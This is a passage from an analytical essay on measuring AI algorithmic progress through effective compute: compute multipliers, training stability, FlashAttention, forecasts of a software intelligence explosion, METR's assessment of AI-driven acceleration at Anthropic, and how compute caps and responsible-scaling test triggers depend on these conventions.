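Someone who believes in scaling could reply, with good reason, that most reported ceilings come from poor tuning or an unfair reference. Khatri and colleagues found that changing one setting of a popular loss function, the limit on how far each update can move the model, changed the ceiling. When they reversed ScaleRL's design choices one at a time, the ceilings all stayed within about 0.02 of each other. The numerical repair that had raised the ceiling by 0.09 made almost no difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the rest of the recipe was good, though it still helped the larger one.

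This may be why *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026), a review that draws on the same study, lists numerical precision and loss design among the choices that mainly affect efficiency, even though they raised the ceiling in the weaker recipe. Whether an idea is a step-change gain can depend on the rest of the recipe.

The reference may also be unfair because it holds too much fixed. Khatri and colleagues' formula applies to one model and one set of training problems, so A is the limit of what more reinforcement learning can achieve, not of what more compute can achieve in general. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fitted ceilings from 0.12 to 0.47 for ten runs of models with 20 million parameters. Models with a lower loss after pre-training generally had higher ceilings. An old reinforcement learning method might therefore pass its apparent limit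 if the developer spent the extra compute on pre-training. The paper fitted ceilings only for its smallest models, because larger ones would have needed about ten times more reinforcement learning compute per run.

The best test of the reply is *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025). The researchers fixed the training text at 200 million tokens and asked how low the loss could go with unlimited compute. Under the standard recipe, making the model larger or repeating the text more often eventually raised the loss, and the best result was 3.75. They then retuned the recipe, most importantly by increasing weight decay, which keeps parameters small and so discourages memorization. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With this tuning, the loss fell steadily as models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43. So the 3.75 limit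 came from poor tuning, as the advocate would expect.

The second one wasn't, or at least they didn't find the settings that would remove it. Kim and colleagues then trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models beat 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model of any size. When both the number of models and their size grow, the estimated limit falls to 3.17. Both limits are extrapolated from models of four sizes, but the three-model ensemble was actually trained.

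The reply therefore holds for many ceilings and is a good reason to distrust a new one. But it can't defend the sufficiency claim in general, because somebody had to find each repair. If we may keep improving the old recipe until it matches the new one, it will always match eventually, and we will learn nothing about compute. Hernandez and Brown's rule for the reference, which allowed some tuning but nothing cleverer, is a reasonable limit. Under that rule, we could increase the old recipe's weight decay but not add ensembling.

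### What to report instead

One remedy is to reset the reference. Once a new recipe does better than the old one could with any amount of compute, the new recipe becomes the reference, and later improvements can be given multipliers again. Developers who update their reference after every accepted change already work this way. However, a total such as "22,000 times since 2012" is a product of multipliers, and it can't be calculated across a reset because that step has no multiplier. Substituting a multiplier from small runs would be misleading. In the two-floor example, it would mean recording a factor of 9 for an improvement that no amount of compute could replace.

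Another option is to measure a different resource. Kim and colleagues couldn't give their best recipe a compute multiplier, so they estimated how much more text the standard recipe would need to match it, and got 5.17 times as much. Their fits suggest that all the recipes would approach nearly the same loss with unlimited text, so the standard recipe could catch up with more data even though it couldn't with more compute alone. This approach works only if more of some other resource would let the old method catch up.

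We can also measure progress in years, as Davidson's forecasts partly do. On the capability scale that Ho, Denain and colleagues built from benchmark scores, capability rose by roughly 0.44 a year between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which were released about 2.4 years apart. A new method that added 0.88 at the same compute would be worth two years of progress, even if the old method could never have matched it. But that period included both new ideas and new chips, so measuring in years can't separate their effects. It also assumes that a gain of 0.44 represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale.

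Publishing both curves is the most informative option, with the range of compute the experiments covered and any ceiling marked as an estimate. This takes more runs than a single multiplier does, and it doesn't give forecasters one factor to multiply by. If only one number can be reported, the difference in performance at equal compute is often safer. In the two-floor example, that difference is 0.2 at every scale, including scales where the multiplier is 8 million or doesn't exist.

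## How are ideas that make more compute usable counted?

Effective compute can't be calculated for an improvement that the old recipe can't match with any amount of compute. It can also undercount ideas that developers needed for larger training runs, because some of these ideas hardly change how much a model learns from each FLOP and so have a compute multiplier close to 1.

Suppose a company can't train with more than 1e24 FLOP because larger runs break down. An engineer finds a fix, and the next run uses 1e25 FLOP. The fix has a multiplier of 1 in tests at 1e22 FLOP, where runs work without it. Effective compute has grown tenfold, and an analyst would credit all of that growth to physical compute rather than to the fix.

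Patel and Han consider removing such limits the main contribution of model research. As models, contexts, clusters and runs grow, gradients (the signals that show how to adjust each parameter) explode or vanish, memory runs out, and training becomes too slow to be practical. They compare early models to sailboats and modern ones to container ships, which aren't necessarily faster but carry far more and don't capsize in rough water. Their own runs were too small to test this claim properly, although their version of the GPT-3 recipe had gradient spikes on one dataset.

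Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their measure misses much of the benefit of ideas that make more compute usable. A simpler rescaling formula and better learning-rate schedules had little measured effect in their experiments, but both make training more reliable. They also list FlashAttention, which saves time and energy without reducing FLOP, and methods for splitting a model across many chips.

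### Keeping large runs stable

Settings that work for a small model can make the training of a large one fail. In a Transformer, attention gives each token a score for its relevance and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. When researchers trained a vision model with 22 billion parameters, the scores became so large that almost all the weight fell on single tokens, and training failed. They fixed this with "qk-layernorm", which rescales the numbers used to compute the scores.

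In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) reproduced the problem in small models by raising the learning rate. Without the fix, training broke down at lower learning rates as models grew. With the fix, they could train a model with 1.2 billion parameters at a learning rate of 0.3, the top of their usual range.

At an ordinary learning rate, a small model trains with or without the fix, so the multiplier should be about 1. A large enough model at the same learning rate trains only with the fix, so the multiplier is undefined. The developer could often train the large model without the fix by lowering the learning rate, but the model would be somewhat worse. The fix would then have an ordinary multiplier, but measuring that multiplier would take a large run.

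Wortsman and colleagues also tested µParam, a set of rules for changing learning rates as a model gets wider. The full version also changes the random starting values. µParam kept the best learning rate nearly the same across sizes but didn't lower the loss, so its multiplier is about 1 when measured against a well-tuned model. It lets developers tune a small model and reuse the learning rate on a large one, where a search would be very expensive.

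The largest models still have stability problems. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, which takes about 9.7e24 FLOP by the six-operations rule. According to the company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the loss spiked repeatedly, and returning to an earlier saved state helped only until the next spike. The engineers traced the spikes to extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers, and assigning tokens to experts seemed to make those values worse.

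They found two remedies, without fully understanding why either works. One caps the extreme values. The other assigns tokens to experts using a slightly older copy of the parameters, which makes training about 20% slower, so they turn it on only after a spike. Neither makes the model learn more per FLOP. It's unclear how far the run would have got without them, but all of the run's 9.7e24 FLOP counts as physical compute.

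An idea with a good multiplier can also create engineering work that gets no multiplier of its own. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on another mixture-of-experts model, attributes some loss spikes to Muon, whose calculations are sensitive to rounding. A comparison of optimizers measures the compute Muon saves, but not the engineering that keeps it from ruining a long run. DeepSeek, by contrast, adopted Muon partly because it made training more stable.

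### FlashAttention

For a text of N tokens, attention produces an N × N table of scores. The standard method writes this table to the chip's large, slow memory and then reads it back, so the chip spends much of its time waiting for these transfers. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) divides the calculation into blocks that fit in the chip's small, fast memory. It keeps running totals, which give the same result without storing the whole table. Training needs the scores again to compute the gradients, and FlashAttention recalculates them because that is faster than reading them from the slow memory.

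They measured both methods on a medium-sized GPT-2 model:

| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (billions of FLOP) | 66.6 | 75.2 |
| Data moved to and from slow memory (GB) | 40.3 | 4.4 |
| Time (milliseconds) | 41.7 | 7.3 |

FlashAttention does 13% more arithmetic than standard attention in less than a fifth of the time. If we count every operation, its multiplier is slightly below 1. Under the six-operations rule, it is exactly 1, because that rule leaves out the arithmetic of comparing tokens with each other.

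A full training run of a small GPT-2 on eight chips took 2.7 days with FlashAttention, compared with 4.7 and 9.5 days for two other implementations that reached the same quality. With the same chips and deadline, a company could therefore train on 1.7 times as much text using FlashAttention as it could using the faster of the other two. The analyst would record this as 1.7 times as much physical compute, just as if the company had bought more chips.

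Using less memory also made longer texts practical. With FlashAttention, the small GPT-2 could read 4,000 tokens at a time, and it trained faster and predicted text better than the 4.7-day version, which read 1,000. Dao and colleagues also trained a model to judge whether a path connects two points in an image, given as a sequence of 16,000 pixels. It was right 61.4% of the time. Earlier Transformers had run out of memory or done no better than guessing on this test, so the gain over them can't be expressed as a finite multiplier.

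Engineers have to keep redoing this kind of work as chips change. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) starts from the design of the fourth version of FlashAttention. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the matrix multiplications are already so well organized that other steps, such as moving data within the chip, can delay them. Reworking those steps made attention 7.3% faster on average.

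### Splitting a model across chips

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training run, at 9.7e24 FLOP, would take a single Nvidia B300 chip about 650 years. This assumes the chip runs at 21% of its peak speed, the rate *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports for training on B300s. A single chip also doesn't have enough memory for a model of that size and the other data that training must store.

Developers therefore divide the work in several ways at once. They can give each group of chips a copy of the model and different text to train on, put different layers on different chips, or split individual layers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains how Meta combined four such methods so that each chip's share of the model fit in its memory.

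Dividing the work among more chips makes them spend more time exchanging results. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a report on Portuguese language models, found that training a model with 7 billion parameters on 16 times as many chips lowered the share of peak speed achieved from 53% to 46%, so training was only 14 times faster. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) reports an efficiency of about 80% when the number of chips rose from 32 to 4,096, so 128 times as many chips made training about 100 times faster. Reaching that efficiency took careful tuning of the software, the network and the layout of the model.

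Apart from small rounding differences, a model trained this way is the same as one trained on a single enormous chip, so the multiplier is 1. All the benefit appears as a larger run.

### Longer contexts

When a model's context grows from 4,000 tokens to a million, each new token has to attend to 250 times as many earlier tokens, and the model has to keep 250 times as much information about them in memory. DeepSeek reduced both the compute and the memory needed by merging neighbouring tokens. Some layers combine every four tokens into one entry and attend to only the 1,024 most relevant entries, while others combine every 128 tokens into one. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that at a million tokens, the new model needs 27% of the previous model's compute per token and 10% of its memory, even though it uses more parameters for each token.

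A multiplier measured on short texts doesn't capture this. Josephson's tests, for example, showed no gain from multi-query attention, which saves memory in a similar way. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* says the method made models slightly worse at any given context length, though later methods recovered most of the loss. By that measure, multi-query attention had a multiplier a little below 1. But without such methods, long contexts would need so much memory that the chips would do almost no useful arithmetic. The essay calls these methods very important but leaves open how to quantify them.

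Much of the effect of these ideas appears as inference compute. When long contexts take less compute, a model can write a longer chain of thought or work through a large collection of documents. If developers also use long chains of thought in reinforcement learning, the training run grows, and the analyst records more training compute.

### One gain, three possible entries

Utilization is the share of its peak speed that a cluster achieves. In the essay's example of double counting, utilization falls from 60% to 40% after the cluster is expanded, and engineers then restore it. That gain can count as a better method or as more compute.

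To put figures on this, suppose the original cluster could perform 1e25 FLOP in one training run if every chip always worked at peak speed. At 60% utilization, it performs 6e24. The company doubles the number of chips, which would give 1.2e25 at the same utilization, but at 40% gives only 8e24. After the engineers' work, the run uses 1.2e25. An analyst could enter the repair in three ways:

| Entry for the repair | Physical compute | Multiplier | Effective compute |
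|---|---|---|---|
| A better method | 8e24 | 1.5 | 1.2e25 |
| More compute | 1.2e25 | 1 | 1.2e25 |
| Both | 1.2e25 | 1.5 | 1.8e25 |

In the first two rows, effective compute has doubled since the previous run. The engineers get credit for 58% of that growth, on a logarithmic scale, in the first row and for none of it in the second. The third row is wrong, because the model was trained with 1.2e25 FLOP and the recipe has not improved. If the company made this mistake every year for four years, it would overstate its effective compute about fivefold.

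If physical compute means the operations actually performed, only the second row follows the definition. Amodei's version is harder to apply because it uses money. If chip prices haven't changed, the company pays the same for each useful FLOP as it did before the expansion, so his curve hasn't shifted. The factor of 1.5 appears only when the repaired cluster is compared with the enlarged cluster before the repair.

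*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also gives an example in which new chips can do arithmetic faster at lower precision, and the company's staff change the training method so that the lower precision hardly hurts the model. If costs fall by a factor of 1.3, that could count as better hardware or as a better method, but counting it as both would again count the same gain twice.

Utilization figures don't show how much engineering went into achieving them. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) calculates 49% for Meta's first 65-billion-parameter Llama model, trained on 2,048 A100 chips. *RAPID-LLM* (2025) cites 38% for the largest Llama 3.1 model, trained on 16,384 newer chips, and Beam's figure is lower still, at 21%. But Beam's B300 chips have about seven times the peak speed of an A100, so each did useful arithmetic roughly three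 times as fast as the chips that trained the first Llama model. In a sample of 22 models, Epoch AI found that utilization rose by a factor of about 1.1 a year, but considered the sample too small to use in its main analysis.

Utilization also can't exceed 100%, so a company at 38% could gain at most another factor of 2.6 on the same chips. This kind of work therefore can't produce a multiplier that keeps growing, but it can keep utilization from collapsing as clusters grow.

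### Lu's logical compute

Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, proposes separating the work that a model requires from the resources used to do it. "Logical compute" is the arithmetic that the model's training would take if every parameter acted on every token and all the numbers had the same precision. The physical burden is power P times elapsed time T, which is energy:

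P·T = logical compute / E

E is the logical compute delivered per unit of energy. Lu divides it roughly into four factors: chips, numerical precision, architecture, and systems (software, communication and utilization).

In the utilization example, the run needs 1.2e25 FLOP of logical compute whatever the cluster's utilization. Suppose the cluster draws 20 megawatts and finishes in 60 days at 60% utilization. At 40% it would take 90 days and, at the same power, use 43 gigawatt-hours instead of 29. The engineers have raised E by a factor of 1.5 without changing logical compute, so their work is counted once, in E. FlashAttention is counted the same way, because it delivers the same training in less time and with less energy.

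The proposal works less well for mixture-of-experts models, because it's unclear which dense model should be the reference. *The Race to Efficiency* (2025), an earlier paper by Lu, bases logical compute on the model's full capacity. For Tian and colleagues' sparse model, logical compute would then be 21 times the compute used, although the model only slightly outperformed a dense one trained with about seven times as much compute as the sparse model. The reference could instead be a dense model that reaches the same loss as the sparse one, but then the factor of about seven is an ordinary compute multiplier.

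Lu also uses Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time as an example of how fast E might grow. But those gains came from new image classifiers, not from more efficient ways of running the old one. Better data and optimizers raise the same problem because they change what a model learns from a given amount of logical compute. Lu describes the four factors as only a heuristic because they interact strongly, so dividing credit among them is partly arbitrary even for gains that clearly belong in E.

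The equation also doesn't cover a run that breaks down. If a training method becomes unstable above 1e24 FLOP, E is defined for smaller runs but not for a run with 1e25 FLOP. After somebody fixes the instability, logical compute can grow tenfold while E stays the same, so the fix still looks like more compute.

### What "more compute" is made of

The causal claim says that AI progressed because compute grew, but compute grew partly because researchers found ways to use more of it. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading models increased by about 4.2 times a year. Each year, chips became 1.41 times faster, developers used 1.69 times as many of them, and training runs lasted 1.53 times as long. (These multiply to a little less than 4.2 because some models lack some of the figures.)

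Using more chips depends on methods for dividing the work, and longer runs depend partly on keeping training stable. In the extreme case where neither improved and clusters and runs stayed the same size, only faster chips would have added compute, and it would have grown less than 6-fold in five years instead of about 1,300-fold. The additional growth required both these ideas and companies paying for more chips, so any division of the credit is as arbitrary as it was for the Transformer and the compute used to train it.

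Beren Millidge's *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) uses a similar argument to explain why researchers took so long to discover scaling, even though anyone can try making a small model bigger. Millidge thinks smooth scaling appeared only after researchers had a suitable objective, rich enough data, a stable architecture, a good optimizer, and the infrastructure to run it all, which is now often the hardest part. The essay relies mostly on practical experience, as Millidge admits, but it fits the evidence on stability and Amodei's list of seven ingredients, which includes normalization and conditioning. Someone who accepts that list can still say that scaling drove progress, but "scaling" then includes a good deal of research.

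Compute also helps researchers find these ideas, since many of the problems first appear in large runs. But once they know what to look for, they may not need a large cluster. Wortsman and colleagues took an instability first reported in large models and reproduced it in a Transformer with 2.4 million parameters. They also used measurements from smaller models to predict that a larger one would become unstable at a learning rate of 0.01, and it did. If compute had stopped growing, researchers could still have studied some of these problems, though they would have had much less reason to.

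## Which forecasts and safety rules depend on the convention?

Whether we attribute progress to compute or to better methods often makes little difference while both are improving. It matters when one of them stops improving, or when a rule limits only one.

Suppose effective compute has been growing 12-fold a year, and a company needs 10,000 times more of it to reach some goal. If the trend continues, the company gets there in about 3.7 years, however analysts divide the 12-fold growth between compute and ideas. Now suppose nobody can get any more chips. An analyst who credited compute with a factor of 4 and ideas with a factor of 3 would expect the goal to take 8.4 years. Another analyst might attribute a factor of 2 out of that 3 to old methods working better in larger runs. That leaves a factor of 1.5 a year for new ideas, and the goal would take 23 years.

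Some well-known forecasts use effective compute in this way. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report estimated how much compute it would take to train something like a human brain, and converted expected progress in algorithms into extra training compute. Its median forecast for artificial general intelligence was 2050. Epoch AI notes that this may have been more than a decade too late because Cotra underestimated progress in software. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE set their training requirements the same way, then estimate how much more effective compute it takes to get from AI that can do 20% of AI research tasks to AI that can do all of them.

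### The software intelligence explosion

Once AI can do AI research, better software might let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, which would improve the software further. If this loop keeps speeding up without new chips, the result is a software intelligence explosion.

Whether progress gets faster depends on r, the returns to research. Each doubling of the total research done so far multiplies the efficiency of AI software by 2^r. In the simplest model, doubling software efficiency also doubles the speed of research, because the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling of total research then takes 2^(1-r) times as long as the one before, so progress keeps accelerating if r is above 1 and keeps slowing if r is below 1. For example, each doubling takes 13% less time than the last when r = 1.2, and 15% more when r = 0.8.

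A common way to estimate r is

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

Here r is the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research inputs. If efficiency grows 3-fold a year while research inputs grow 2.5-fold, r is ln 3 / ln 2.5, or 1.2. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, and many of them assume the 3-fold rate. If the true rate were 10-fold, as Anson Ho guesses, r would roughly double.

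Scale-dependent gains make the top of this fraction too large. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose mixture of experts has a multiplier of 1.1 when researchers discover it, and 4 after training runs have grown 1000-fold. An analyst who enters the 4 credits research with a gain that mostly depended on larger runs. In such an explosion, compute would barely grow, so a similar discovery would be worth only 1.1.

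How much this matters depends on how companies measure their progress. In Davidson's main example, which also uses invented numbers, a company trains its best model of 2025 with 1e25 FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3e25. The 2025 methods would have needed 1e26 FLOP to match the 2026 model, so the usual calculation gives

1e26 / 3e25 = about 3

Davidson guesses that the rumoured gains of "10x/year" inside AI companies come from this kind of calculation. To see what the new methods would be worth without more compute, the company should instead train a smaller model with the 2026 methods and 1e25 FLOP, then ask how much compute the 2025 methods would need to match that. If the answer is 2.5e25, the gain is

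2.5e25 / 1e25 = 2.5

Davidson thinks the real bias is small because companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months. If compute triples in a year, it grows by only about a third in three months, so a new method has little time to benefit from larger runs before the company records its multiplier.

But even a small bias could matter if r is close to 1. In the example, the first gain is 3.3 before rounding, and replacing it with 2.5 lowers r by about a quarter. An r of 1.2 would become 0.9, which changes the forecast from an explosion to progress that slows down. This shows why Davidson wants companies to publish both calculations, although the figures are invented and don't show that r is below 1.

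Frequent measurement also doesn't solve the problem that some improvements depend on growth in compute. Suppose a method has no benefit at last year's scale and a multiplier of 1.3 at this year's. Without the growth in compute, the company would have had no reason to adopt it. Forethought describes many pools of possible improvements, each of which opens up when training runs reach a certain size. If compute stopped growing, no new pools would open, and researchers would gradually use up the ones already open.

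But this picture could also make an explosion more likely. We can't infer much about the improvements available at 1e32 FLOP from those available at 1e27, so if an explosion began after a large build-up of chips, there might be far more to discover than we would expect from past rates.

Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, reads the same evidence more pessimistically than Davidson. Existing models of the explosion treat software progress as the product of research effort, or of research effort and compute for experiments. None that Ho knows of explicitly includes growth in training compute as a source of software progress, so they may overstate the contribution of research effort. Looking into the question made Ho consider an explosion less likely, but Ho doesn't rule it out, because AI researchers might find many gains that don't depend on scale or build better practice environments for reinforcement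 learning. Ho gives "something like a 15% chance" to five orders of magnitude of software progress in one year.

The two views differ partly because they use different baselines. The Transformer's advantage over an LSTM keeps growing as training runs get larger, but most of that growth disappears when the baseline is last quarter's recipe. Forethought estimates that fixing compute at 1e18 FLOP lengthens the doubling time of efficiency from 7 months to 13, which would cut r almost in half. Davidson is probably right about gains over recent recipes, but published estimates of r mostly rely on historical data, where the correction could be large.

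### How much of Anthropic's acceleration is due to AI?

Anthropic's models began to improve faster in late 2025, which gave both sides a way to test their views. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* listed several possible causes. One was that AI had made Anthropic's researchers much more productive. Another was an unusually large increase in training compute, since Anthropic's Mythos model cost about five times as much as its predecessors. Such an increase would bring future progress forward but couldn't continue at the same rate.

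METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, then spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the assessment, reports that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The measure was Anthropic's own version of an index that combines many benchmarks. The central estimate was 1.9 times, and other ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

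METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the current acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR thought other factors had played a larger part in late 2025. Outsiders can't check the 80% estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

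Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share is below 50%. Training compute, which METR ruled out, is only one of the ways a company uses chips. It also uses them to test ideas, and Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers had become more productive would give them more compute for experiments. The argument uses a production function (a formula for how inputs combine to make an output) from Ryan Greenblatt:

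software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI makes researchers four times as productive and research compute stays the same, software progress becomes 4^0.55, or about 2.1, times as fast. But an extra chip is now also worth 2.1 times as much to the company, because its researchers have more ideas to test. If chips still cost the same, the company should add them until it has four times as many for research, which would make progress four times as fast as it was originally.

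On a logarithmic scale, labour contributes 55% of that gain and compute 45%, whatever the size of the productivity boost. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to research compute. The remaining 20% is still due to other causes.

The weakest assumption is that chips still cost the same, because Anthropic would have to buy more of them in a tight market or take them from training and paying customers. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, reports Tadepalli's reply that the cost of an extra chip would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling for AI to get 80% of the credit it shares with research compute. Anthropic would then have made less than a third of the increase that would be best at constant prices. Tadepalli finds that implausible after a full year.

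The two shares, 80% and 44%, may not conflict, because they can answer different questions. If AI hadn't become useful for research, Anthropic might have lost both the faster researchers and the reason to give them more chips, and with them 80% of the acceleration. If AI had become just as useful but research compute had grown only at its old rate, the company would still have had the 44% that AI contributed directly. According to Barlark, Tadepalli's charitable reading is that METR credited AI with the effects of the extra compute. That would be reasonable for explaining what started the acceleration, but misleading for judging whether it would survive a shortage of chips.

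The choice of convention also affects how much AI must have sped up researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats overall capabilities as effective compute. If training compute grows no faster than before, the multipliers must grow more than twice as fast to double the overall rate. The factor is 1 + 1/s, where s is the share of past growth that came from multipliers. It is 3 if that share was half, 2.5 if it was two thirds, and 6 if it was 20%, as Hernandez and Brown's figures imply for 2012 to 2018.

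Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty, then squares it to get a 4- to 9-fold speedup for researchers, assuming that labour and research compute matter about equally and that only labour has sped up. Cotra raises this to about 10 because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. But if research compute grew in step with labour, as Tadepalli thinks it should have, the squaring step doesn't apply, and the speedup before the adjustment for harder ideas is only 2- to 3-fold.

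Anthropic's staff informally estimate their speedup at about 12 times. If they are right, research compute probably hasn't kept pace, since the formula would otherwise predict 12 times as much software progress, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. This is some evidence against Tadepalli, but people aren't very good at judging how much a tool speeds them up.

Davidson's view of the intelligence explosion also depends on how much compute Anthropic gave its researchers, which isn't known. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback loop into three stages: better models supply more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better models. The second stage fails if experiments can't keep up with ideas. Davidson argues that the strongest versions of this bottleneck view must be wrong, because Anthropic has already got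 a speedup of about 2 from more labour while the growth of compute hasn't accelerated. If Anthropic gave its researchers much more compute, as Tadepalli argues, the speedup is much weaker evidence against a bottleneck, because the extra compute may have relieved it.

METR also reported no bottlenecks that would clearly stop further acceleration. According to Barlark, Tadepalli agrees about the next year, but attributes this to Anthropic's ability to keep adding research compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so nobody outside the company can tell which explanation the evidence favours. Davidson treats the assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that an explosion will follow.

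### What would a cap on compute achieve?

Some proposals to slow down AI would limit the size of training runs. One of them, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Forethought discusses, recommends a maximum of 1e24 FLOP. The proposal assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold every year. At that rate, a run at the limit in five years would match one that takes 2.4e26 FLOP today. To prevent this, the proposal would also ban research on better algorithms, which it says may be "controversial and normally a bad idea".

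Forethought argues that if most past gains depended on scale, the cap would work better than this calculation suggests, and the ban on research would be less necessary. The threefold rate comes from a period when training runs were growing quickly. If efficiency doubled only every 13 months with compute held fixed, a run at the limit would match 2.5e25 FLOP after five years, about a tenth of what the threefold rate gives. Even that may be too high, because the 13-month estimate still includes the one-time change from LSTMs to Transformers.

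But the evidence for scale-dependence comes mostly from pre-training loss. Better data or longer reasoning could still raise capabilities under a cap. Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks also depends on scale, because a model that almost never succeeds rarely earns a reward to learn from, but it found no conclusive evidence. Developers could also use models from before the cap as teachers. Training DeepSeek's R1, for example, took more compute than the proposed limit, but training a small student model on its answers took far less. A cap therefore has to specify whether the teacher's compute counts.

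Scale-dependence makes the opposite policy less promising. The AI 2040 plan would let training runs grow from 1e26 FLOP to 1e32 by 2035 while slowing research on algorithms. Forethought doubts this could work, because a method whose advantage grows with scale becomes easier to notice as runs get larger. If an undiscovered architecture had the same advantage in scaling slope over the Transformer as the Transformer has over the LSTM, its multiplier over the Transformer would grow about 200-fold during that millionfold increase in compute.

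A limit on individual training runs also leaves companies free to run thousands of smaller experiments. Tadepalli concludes that regulators have more reason to restrict research compute too if it explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. Such a restriction would achieve less if METR's 80% is entirely a direct effect of AI labour. But AI labour also runs on chips, so a limit on all of a company's compute would slow the company down either way.

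### Effective compute as a trigger for safety tests

AI companies have used effective compute in their safety rules to decide when to retest a model for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required new tests after every 4-fold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 called for retesting after a 2-fold increase or a major algorithmic breakthrough. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 aimed for tests after every 6-fold increase and every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

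A rule based on effective compute can detect improvements that a rule based on FLOP alone would miss. If a company found a multiplier of 10 and trained its next model with the same compute as before, the new model would not trigger the FLOP rule, even if it was far more capable.

The drawback is that the company has to estimate the multiplier. If physical compute grows fourfold a year, the time between tests depends heavily on how fast the company thinks its methods are improving.

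| Trigger | If methods don't improve | If methods improve 3-fold a year | If methods improve 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6 months | 3.3 months | 2.3 months |
| 4-fold | 12 months | 6.7 months | 4.5 months |
| 6-fold | 15.5 months | 8.7 months | 5.8 months |

Both the 3-fold and the 10-fold rate are well within the range of published estimates. Post-training adds more uncertainty. Epoch AI found an estimate in Anthropic's policy that post-training improves effective compute 3-fold a year. The estimate is labeled informal and comes with no explanation. At that rate, post-training alone would trigger the 4-fold rule in about 15 months.

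The result also depends on what the company measures. Reasoning training's roughly tenfold multiplier, measured on difficult science questions, would have triggered all three rules, but a company that measured fiction writing might have triggered none of them. If the concern is help with biological weapons, the science questions are a better guide than the fiction, but "4-fold effective compute" doesn't specify which to measure.

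When the old recipe can't match the new model at any scale, there is no multiplier to compare with the trigger, yet this is when new tests are most useful. OpenAI's separate condition for breakthroughs covers this case. So do fixed time limits, which work even if nobody can calculate effective compute.

By July 2026, Anthropic's policy also had a threshold for the rate of progress. As Cotra summarizes it, AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress when Anthropic observes or expects capability gains at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. The speedup must also plausibly come from AI automating that research, rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

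Under the second condition, a safety rule depends on how credit is divided between AI and other inputs. METR's central estimate is that progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, an increase of 0.9. If AI caused 80% of that increase, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times the old one. If AI caused 44%, which is Tadepalli's figure, it would have raised the rate to about 1.4 times the old one. The rule doesn't necessarily require AI alone to double the rate, but a company that wanted to avoid the threshold could point to the research compute and argue that other inputs had grown faster. A stricter reader could answer that the company added the compute because of AI, so AI is still the cause.

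Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't part of the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the models it had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold.

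The most useful missing figure is the growth rate of Anthropic's research compute before and after October 2025. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute, but it would take a series of snapshots to show whether research compute grew faster once AI started doing more of the research.
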